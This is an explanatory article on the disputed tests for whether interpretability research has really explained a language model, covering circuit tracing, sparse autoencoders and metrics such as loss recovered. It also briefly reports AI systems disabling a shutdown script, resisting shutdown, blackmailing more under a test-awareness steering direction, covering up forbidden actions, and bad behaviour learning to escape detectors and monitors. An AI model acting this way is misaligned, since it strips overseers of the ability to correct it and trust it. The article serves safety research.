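# How to tell whether a frontier AI model has been mechanistically understood: the disputed tests

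## What a mechanistic explanation of a language model is

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Today it mainly studies large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure but not the computations the model learns, so researchers who want to know how a model produces an answer have to work backwards from the network itself.

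Researchers disagree about when a mechanistic explanation of a language model has succeeded. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The paper concludes that the model gets there partly by two internal steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and supports this with experiments on the model. It acknowledges two weaknesses. The team drew its diagram of the steps from a more readable stand-in for the model, and it chose its examples from the cases where the method worked.

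In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that interpretability papers often report hand-picked examples, omit failures and skip comparisons with simpler methods, which rewards explanations for being persuasive. They also advise researchers to check a stand-in like the one used to produce the diagram on the particular model and task before drawing strong conclusions from it. Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on what their method discovers, and compare it to a microscope, whose worth lies in what people find with it.

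### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, the layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, for instance from the position of "Dallas" to the position of the final "is". Multi-layer perceptron layers, or MLPs, process the information at each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total at each position, so that after layer L the total is

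total after layer L = starting list for the token + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split the model's final state into contributions from separate parts. The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Its parameters, the strengths of the connections inside the network, stay the same once training ends.

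The model uses the total at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the Dallas prompt, "Austin" has the highest probability.

Loss measures how good such probabilities are. For each token of a text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

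loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

If the text continues with "Austin", that token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 3.0 if the model gave it 0.05. Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss through small adjustments that each make the correct next token slightly more likely.

A low loss shows that a model predicts text well, but not how it does so. Two models can give identical answers while one relies on a sound general procedure and the other on a brittle shortcut. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers can record every parameter and activation of a model and still have little idea how it will respond to a new prompt. They can also alter an activation while the model is running and observe the effect on the output, which is how most experiments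 in this field work.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious place to look for meaning is the neuron, a single unit of the network whose activation a researcher can read directly. If one neuron were strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else, and turning it up pushed the model's output towards blue things, it would be fair to call it the neuron for blue. Many neurons are harder to label, because the same one may be active for several concepts that seem unrelated to people.

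The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In a space of a thousand dimensions, only a thousand directions can be at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be nearly at right angles, and a model can give each concept one of these. The directions overlap slightly, but this seldom does much harm because only a few concepts are present in any one passage. As a result, each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that neurons with several meanings can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own. Some recent work treats neurons as readable enough to study as they are.

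If superposition is right, the better unit of analysis is the feature, a direction or pattern in the activations that represents one concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation change the behaviour associated with it. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction. Researchers can measure its strength by projecting the activations onto that direction, and can strengthen the concept by adding more of the direction to the activations. Many concepts fit this picture reasonably well, but researchers have also found representations that do not.

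A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a behaviour. It can be drawn as part of a graph of everything the network computes, where the nodes are features or larger components and the edges show how information flows between them. The well-studied induction circuit continues repeated sequences, so after A B C A B it predicts C. In a two-layer model made only of attention, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. When B appears again, another head uses that information to find C and raises its score as the next token.

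### How researchers build a readable substitute

Features need not line up with neurons, so researchers have to search for them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features at a time.

1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations, h, at one chosen place.
2. An encoder turns each h into a much longer list, z, with one entry for each candidate feature.
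3. A decoder rebuilds an approximation of h by adding up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its entry in z.
4. An algorithm adjusts encoder and decoder together to make this quantity small: (squared error of the rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries in z).

The second term pushes most entries of z to zero, with a strength set by λ. Designers usually fix the length of each direction in the decoder. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without switching off any features, by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the directions to compensate. This procedure makes no reference to what the features mean. A person or another language model names each feature afterwards, by looking through the passages on which it is most active.

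A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model but not the computation that produced them. To address this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder's encoder takes the layer's input, its decoder is trained to produce the layer's output, and the same kind of penalty keeps most features at zero. The result is a wider copy of the layer in which only a few units are active at a time.

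For the Haiku study, the Anthropic team used a cross-layer transcoder, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear once in a diagram instead of ten times. The transcoder approximates each MLP's output by summing contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones, and the team trains all the features jointly. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

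A replacement model is the original model with each MLP replaced by the transcoder's imitation of it and the attention layers left unchanged. Small errors build up from layer to layer, and the replacement often predicts a different next token from the original. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record where its attention layers moved information and how it rescaled its activations, and hold both fixed. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the imitation.

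The local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly because its error terms make up for whatever the features missed. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

In this construction, with attention and rescaling held fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The input to any feature is the sum of the influences that reach it. An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt as edges between nodes. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the weak ones.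 With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and researchers sort them by hand into groups with related meanings.

### The Dallas prompt, explained

Claude 3.5 Haiku might have produced "Austin" from a memorised association between Dallas, capitals and Austin, or by identifying the state and then that state's capital. In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of features for Dallas strengthens a group for Texas, and that features for the word "capital" strengthen a group they labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a group labelled "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut that operates alongside this two-step route.

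This account describes the replacement model, so the team tested whether it holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They pushed groups of features in Haiku below zero, one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

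In the most telling experiment, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not by itself produce that answer, so the result is good evidence that an intermediate step through the state exists and affects the output.

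This evidence covers one prompt, and even there the explanation is incomplete. No one can interpret the error terms. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there. The team describes its diagram of a few labelled groups as a subjective simplification of a much larger graph.

### What "understood" can mean

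People who say a model has been understood may mean any of three things, and the Dallas case helps distinguish them.

A description of a model's parts, such as a dictionary of 30 million labelled features, need not show how those features combine to produce an output such as "Austin". The dictionary may not be unique either. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features are the same.

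Another kind of explanation covers one behaviour. The Dallas graph explains a single token of output. The induction circuit explains a behaviour across many prompts, but its cleanest version is in a tiny model. Here too, some claims are stronger than others. Showing that changing a feature alters a behaviour is much easier than showing that one has found the mechanism behind it.

The most demanding kind of understanding is the ability to answer questions about the whole model, such as whether it lacks some dangerous capability or how it would act in a situation no one has tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this when it defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. The Dallas graph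 would not let anyone do that for Claude 3.5 Haiku as a whole, and Lindsey and colleagues do not suggest that it would.

A formal definition might settle which of these achievements counts, but the field has not agreed on one. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that satisfying definitions even of a feature were "elusive". Simon, Kunin and colleagues, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), observed that the community "does not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description, although they point to a recent proposal that frames it in terms of causes. They say many researchers rely instead on the working assumptions that activations encode the variables of a computation, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits add up to algorithms a person can follow at some level. Barez and colleagues, in a survey of methods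 up to mid-2026, likewise find that authors use "concept", "feature" and even "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition, so they argue over tests, mainly four. In the substitution test, researchers replace the model with a readable substitute and measure how much of the original performance remains. In the coverage test, they calculate the share of a model's parts, or of the prompts tried, for which they have an acceptable explanation. In the prediction test, people use an explanation to forecast behaviour they have not yet observed, then check the forecast. In the planted-flaw test, one team deliberately trains a bad behaviour into a model and challenges others to find it.

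## What researchers have said would count as success

Which of these tests matters most depends on what one wants from interpretability, and the field's leaders and critics have wanted different things. Few have stated their goals precisely enough for an experiment to show whether anyone has met them.

### A scan that finds most problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a long-run aim he calls a "brain scan". This check-up of a state-of-the-art model would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). It would also reveal the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, scanning before and after a treatment to check progress.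 Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

To turn this into a test, one group could list the problems a model has while another scans the model without seeing the list. The result would be

detection rate = problems the scan finds / problems the model has

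The 2027 goal implies a high rate, but its wording leaves every part of the calculation open.

To tell whether a scan has found "most" of a model's problems, we need a full list of them. Nobody has such a list for a released model, and the scan would be unnecessary if they did. Testers can avoid this difficulty by planting flaws themselves. In the test Amodei describes, several teams found the planted flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools, but there was only one flaw to find, and people had chosen it. Even with a longer list, a scan that found six of ten problems would have found most of them, though the four it missed might be the most serious.

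The detection rate for "problems" depends on what counts as one problem. A weakness to jailbreaks could count as one or as thousands, one for each prompt that works. A gap in a model's reasoning ability also differs greatly from an inclination to seek power, so a single percentage covering both would mean little.

To test whether a scan finds problems "reliably", researchers need to set a minimum detection rate and a limit on false alarms. Suppose investigators check a model for 200 bad tendencies and it has 10 of them. A scan that catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will find 9 and raise 19 false alarms, so about two in three alarms will be false. That may be good enough if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but probably not if it blocks a release.

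Amodei argues that governments should not yet mandate such scans, because it is unclear what a law would require companies to do. He also says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since each advance lets researchers see more. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not define what would count as meeting the 2027 goal. He also leaves open how much understanding a scan would take. He first describes an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, but later asks what use it would be to know every concept and circuit in one. The scan he goes on to describe is a diagnostic tool, which may not require a full account of the model, just as doctors can diagnose a disease without a full account of the patient.

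Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. His reason, in extracts published on the forum Tildes, is that networks are too complex and messy for anyone to offer the robust guarantees that some people want. His objection is compatible with a scan that often finds problems, but not with treating a clean result as a guarantee.

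### A circuit that is necessary and sufficient

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a statement of his personal views, he compares this to using a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions programmers did not know they were making. Adding print statements to faulty code gives only a few clues at a time, and these can mislead. Gao also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail on later and different models.

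He admits he has no watertight definition of full understanding. Instead, he proposes measurements, which yield tests that an explanation can fail.

Researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, use that explanation alone to estimate how active the feature should be on each piece of text, and put the estimates into the running model in place of the real values. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters about the feature. In a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Gao had already asked for explanations of features that are both necessary and sufficient. Labels based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly don't meet this standard. They may show that the strongest activations all occur on mentions of Texas, but not whether every mention of Texas activates the feature or what causes the weaker activations.

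For a circuit, the two conditions are:

- Sufficient: if researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, the behaviour remains.
- Necessary: if researchers ablate the circuit, the behaviour disappears.

Gao's preferred check is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations inside the model with activations from other inputs that their explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swaps should not change the output. The Dallas experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suppressed groups of features, give some evidence that those features are necessary. They do not show that the features are sufficient, because the rest of the network was still running.

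Gao measures progress by how small the circuits have become and how strictly researchers test them. In 2022, a team published a circuit for the simple behaviour of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. (After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".) The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and the team did not try to explain the MLP layers. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, Gao's team now finds circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons.

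Gao's team also uses a harsher ablation. Researchers often replace each part outside a circuit with its average activation over examples of the same task. That average still carries whatever the examples have in common, such as the fact that each sentence mentions two people, so the parts meant to be disabled still help the model perform the task. Gao's team averages over the whole range of training text instead, which removes most of that help.

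These circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao accepts that the method cannot scale to frontier models, but he hopes it could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He reports that every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics he and his colleagues can devise, which means that nobody has passed the strictest version of his test on a model of any size. Gao takes the zero scores as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure improvement.

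Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire offers newer support for the ambitious side in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. If he is right, researchers could study the network itself instead of a substitute. But labelling the neurons would meet only part of Gao's standard, because researchers would still have to show that a particular set of them is enough to produce a particular behaviour.

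A commenter on Gao's essay asks what full understanding could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a system, the commenter argues, no one will achieve it, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant parts for one question at a time would not solve the problem, because a perfect answer requires ruling out any structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it, and to do that the person would again have to understand the whole network. Gao could settle for answers that are much better supported than those from other methods, but the commenter doubts that this would still count as "ambitious".

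The commenter adds that even the modest version is hard in practice, partly because of self-repair. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment understates what the ablated part was doing. Tests of necessity can therefore mislead, because a behaviour may survive the loss of the circuit that normally produces it.

Another commenter defends the ambition to understand mechanisms because using a detector to guide training creates pressure towards models whose bad behaviour escapes the detector. An account of the mechanism would let developers correct the cause, and may be harder to evade. Under Amodei's plan to scan, treat and scan again, a clean second scan could mean either that the treatment had worked or that it had only hidden the symptom.

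### Results on chosen tasks

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues propose judging all interpretability work, including attempts at complete reverse-engineering, by measured results on tasks. They reject the usual measure of how closely a readable substitute matches the original.

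Some researchers start with an aim that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. They then choose a proxy task, which measures progress towards that aim on today's models. For hidden goals, the task could be to find a secret goal deliberately planted in a model. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would change their minds about progress on the larger aim. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, including those that never look inside the model, and using complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

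Nanda and colleagues also want results that do not depend on the vocabulary of interpretability. For example, a feature might affect the output, and the examples that activate it most strongly might suggest that it represents awareness of being tested. They consider this weaker evidence than finding that the model blackmails people more often when researchers build a direction from test-related prompts and add it to the activations.

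Their own work on sparse autoencoders did much to persuade them. They spent much of 2024 on these, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. Zero error seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be. They learned more from testing a falsifiable prediction, that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data. By and large, it did not.

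Researchers can meet the pragmatic standard without studying a model's mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and concluded that it could not reconcile finishing the problems with accepting shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clarified prompt. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about why, because outsiders cannot inspect those models. Their explanation was reliable for Gemini in this situation but did not apply to every other model.

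Researchers who judge interpretability by task performance recognize that a score can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. A lie detector that reacts only to open admissions in a model's reasoning would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that the scoring distorts the field. Work on internals takes extra resources and still has to beat black-box methods on the same task, so the projects that survive are the ones that do, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have named the practical uses of their theories in advance.

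Nanda and colleagues answer that a proxy task can test understanding itself. Anyone who claims to have found a mechanism can use it to predict what an intervention will do, or to construct an input that should fool the model, and then check the result. This position is much closer to Gao's, since his ablation tests are also predictions about interventions. The two sides still differ over completeness. Nanda and colleagues think that networks have some legible structure that accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics, which they are content to ignore or put bounds on.

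### An explanation short enough to hold

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the tail is often where the danger lies. Much of a model's complexity, they say, goes into cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and an explanation brief enough to grasp will leave those cases out. Their argument about length runs roughly as follows:

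1. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes.
2. Ideally, an explanation should fit in a person's short-term memory, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably build a far simpler model that did the same job.
4. Developers seem to need the complex model.
5. So a paragraph is unlikely to capture its behaviour.

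An explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. To pass this test, it would have to be simple enough for a person to hold in mind and still let them predict what the model does in unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation can do both.

Some researchers point to explanations that failed when conditions changed. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers saw a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to carry out one task. Those parts performed less well when the team slightly changed the task's format. These cases show that a neat explanation can easily turn out to be partial, but they don't rule out a better one.

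The third step in the argument from length is the weak one, because an explanation does not have to do the model's job. A researcher can explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin without listing every city and capital it has memorised, and can look up the particulars when a question depends on them. Eric Ho, also of Goodfire, makes a related reply in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He argues that biologists have made sense of complex systems by studying them at different levels of abstraction, despite imperfect measurements, whereas researchers can read every activation of a neural network and run as many experiments on it as their computers allow. He also cites the finding that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, a compact mechanism inside a very large network.

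Full access makes measurement easier but doesn't shorten the explanation. Addition has a simple rule for researchers to find. For a harder case, Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved that problem ages ago. Nobody knows whether a tendency to deceive can be explained by a simple rule, as addition can, or is more like recognising pedestrians.

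Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the field's returns so far "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford's website, answers a similar charge with examples. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer, and the discovery of "register tokens" improved transformers that process images. These are real returns, but they don't show that anyone can explain a whole model.

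The two sceptics, Hendrycks and Hiscott, favour studying the inside of models through representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, for example to make a model more honest. They also use Amodei's MRI comparison to support their own approach, since an MRI scan detects blood flow in regions of the brain and cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. If a scan built from such large-scale patterns found most problems, it would provide the check-up Amodei wants, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could still say that studying neurons and circuits had been unnecessary.

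### A complete account or a dependable answer

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a complete account of networks' mechanisms, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) by Jack Lindsey, the first author of the Haiku study. The team had mainly pursued that account by breaking networks into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned towards research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team has also begun to describe model cognition at other levels of abstraction, which brings it a little closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

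Lindsey concedes that full understanding is no longer the team's first priority, and the new programme assumes that researchers can do useful work before achieving it. His reasons include that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that investigators need to explain incidents in which AI systems attacked real people and computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reasons make interpretability more urgent but leave open how much of a network anyone could eventually explain. They also support continued study of models' internals, because developers will depend more on monitors that read activations if written reasoning becomes less informative.

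Investigators can test an explanation of one incident, such as why a model attacked a particular server, without understanding most of the network. They can propose a cause, change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Ruling out any hidden tendency to deceive is harder, because that is a claim about the whole network, including parts that nobody has examined.

Nanda and colleagues would look for support in results on proxy tasks, such as finding hidden goals that other researchers had planted in models. Gao worries that a method which works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and wants an account of the mechanism to show when that will happen. A mathematician commenting on his essay raises an intermediate possibility, that researchers might find explanations that each hold for one region of possible inputs and together cover all the inputs that matter. These explanations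 would support a "no" for the regions they covered, but someone would still have to show that they had left out no input that mattered. These views differ on whether anyone can depend on that "no" while much of the network remains unexplained.

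## Measuring how much performance a readable substitute keeps

One way to measure what remains unexplained is to swap a readable substitute into the model and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This test needs no human judgement. An experiment on GPT-4 gave a score above 98%, but only 10% on a stricter scale.

### Loss recovered

Researchers make three measurements on the same text:

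- L_original is the loss of the untouched model.
- L_substitute is the loss with the readable substitute in place. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers take the activations at one layer, rebuild them from the active features, and let the later layers continue from the rebuilt version.
- L_ablated is the loss when they ablate the same part and put nothing useful in its place.

The score is the share of the damage from ablation that the substitute undoes:

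loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_substitute) / (L_ablated − L_original)

A substitute that predicts as well as the original scores 100%, and one that does no better than ablation scores 0%.

The score depends heavily on how researchers ablate. They may set the activations to zero, replace them with an average, add random noise or use activations from another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that the field has no consensus on best practice. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 and the substitute 2.124. The substitute scores 98.5% if setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 10, but only 93.8% if a milder ablation raises it to 4.

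The score also depends on which part of the model is replaced. Deleting one MLP layer may do little harm, because the rest of the residual stream still gets through. If the deletion raised the loss only to 2.3, a substitute that gave a loss of 2.124 would score 59%.

Setting the whole residual stream to zero is especially harsh because it erases everything the earlier layers computed. A model that guessed evenly among about 22,000 tokens would have a loss of 10. Almost any substitute that preserves common words and basic grammar will have a far lower loss.

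In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated how high such scores need to be. One of them, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, observed that even when scored with the milder method of replacing activations with their average, GPT-2 small gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, lacks almost all the abilities that made GPT-4 remarkable. A score that would rate it highly as a substitute for GPT-4 mostly measures performance on the parts of language that are easy to predict.

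### Converting loss into training compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter scale. It measures how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the substitute in place, as a share of the compute used to train the original.

The conversion relies on a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute. In a common form, the loss has a floor, set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and a reducible part that shrinks as compute C grows:

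L(C) = L_floor + A × C^(−α)

Here A and α are constants that researchers fit to a family of models. Solving for compute gives

compute-equivalent score = [(L_substitute − L_floor) / (L_original − L_floor)]^(−1/α)

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how far the two scores can diverge. The original model has a loss of 2.0, of which 0.3 is reducible, so the floor is 1.7. Ablation raises the loss to 10, and α is 0.15. For a substitute worth 10% of the training compute:

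1. The reducible loss is 0.3 × 0.1^(−0.15) = 0.3 × 1.413 = 0.424.
2. The total loss is 1.7 + 0.424 = 2.124.
3. The loss recovered is (10 − 2.124) / (10 − 2.0) = 98.5%.

A substitute that performs as well as a model trained with 90% of the original's compute has a loss of about 2.005 and recovers 99.94% of the loss. A very poor substitute and a very good one differ by less than 1.5 percentage points of loss recovered. The table extends the example to other values and to the milder ablation.

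| Share of training compute | Loss with substitute | Loss recovered (ablated loss 10) | Loss recovered (ablated loss 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.005 | 99.94% | 99.76% |
| 50% | 2.033 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 2.124 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 2.299 | 96.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.546 | 93.2% | 72.7% |

The compute-equivalent score requires a scaling curve for the model's family, which outsiders seldom have, and small errors in the curve change the score a lot. If α were 0.10 in this example, the substitute with a loss of 2.124 would be worth 3% of the compute instead of 10%. If α were 0.20, it would be worth 18%. If α were still 0.15 but the reducible loss were doubled to 0.6, it would be worth 29%. The score can distinguish a substitute worth a tenth of the compute from one worth nine-tenths, but a difference of a few percentage points means little unless researchers know the curve well.

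### The GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao's team, then at OpenAI, applied both scales to GPT-4. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. For each token, the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising large entries. When they put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-4, the substitute recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero, and the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

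Although GPT-4 has long since stopped being a frontier model, this 2024 result remains useful because it gives both scores for one experiment. The experiment replaced the activations at a single layer and ran the rest of GPT-4 as usual, so the 10% does not measure how much of the model the team understood. Nobody had to understand the features either, because the encoder, itself a trained network, computed how active each one should be. The score would almost certainly have been lower if researchers had estimated those values from written descriptions.

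A substitute can score highly even if nobody could read it. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features, only one active at a time, could rebuild activations perfectly by giving every possible state its own feature. It would be an enormous lookup table that reveals no structure. The test therefore needs either a limit on the substitute's size or a separate check that people can understand its parts.

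### Ninety per cent of the bits

Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood Research, set out one of the most demanding versions of the test in August 2023. It appears in his comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay by Charbel-Raphaël (2023). He thought mechanistic interpretability would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and he listed what that would involve:

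1. Researchers divide the model, or its behaviour, into parts.
2. They can nearly always explain a part picked at random.
3. Each explanation accounts for 90% of the "bits of optimization" applied to the part, and the missing 10% is not predictably more or less important than the rest.
4. They can combine the explanations into an overall understanding and query it to answer interesting questions.

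"Bits of optimization" is a loose measure of how much training has shaped a part. Greenblatt roughly translates this into compute by saying that the explanations should be enough to build an AI that works as well as the original would have after 90% of its training. He expects this to correspond to a loss recovered well above 99%, which is consistent with the 99.94% in the illustrative example.

Picking parts at random rules out hand-picked successes such as Anthropic's Dallas example.

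Greenblatt also guesses that human concepts could shorten the explanation to no less than a thousandth of the model's size. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimates at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He seems to count one bit per parameter, which leaves a billion bits after the reduction, and 10 bits per word. Developers usually store each parameter in several bits, so the true figure could be much larger. Reading 100 million words at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take more than 800 days.

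Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted an explanation that fits in a paragraph, but Greenblatt accepts one that may fill a library, provided that people can consult it reliably. He doubted that researchers were anywhere near writing one. He complained in 2023 that explanations usually performed worse than far smaller models would, even for hand-picked parts of a model. One of his examples was a study of neurons that detect curves in images. Its explanation recovered about half the loss, which he thought was probably well under 10% of the bits.

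### How well written explanations score

Scores tend to be much lower when researchers test a written explanation directly, by forcing part of the model to do only what the explanation describes.

Nanda's best example in the discussion with Greenblatt and colleagues was a single attention head in GPT-2 small. The head appears to do "copy suppression", lowering the score of a token the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. When researchers restricted the head to roughly this kind of operation, it kept 77% of its effect on the loss across ordinary text. Under a more specific account of how the head chooses what to suppress, the figure fell to between 30% and 40%. Shlegeris replied that he would not call this a complete explanation.

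Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, did worse. Shlegeris guessed that code performing strict induction would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of the performance lost when such a head's output is replaced with its average. Greenblatt thought this was about right, based on causal scrubbing experiments. Nanda had never claimed that the heads did only induction. Both sides could therefore agree that the explanation was correct but disagree about whether it covered a large part of what the heads do.

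They also disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation must keep. Greenblatt argued for a threshold of about 99%, based on a calculation he described as rough. His baseline predicted each token from simple word frequencies, which is much harder to beat than ablation to zero. He estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% on that scale would perform no better than GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor. Such an explanation could cover only what the two models share and miss whatever made GPT-4 more capable or more dangerous.

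Nanda found this point compelling but doubted that useful work needs anything like 99%. He expects much of a model to be messy heuristics, so he thought reaching that figure would be extraordinary. He also suggested that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 mostly in a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets the answer right. Explaining those places could be valuable even if the explanation recovered little of the overall loss.

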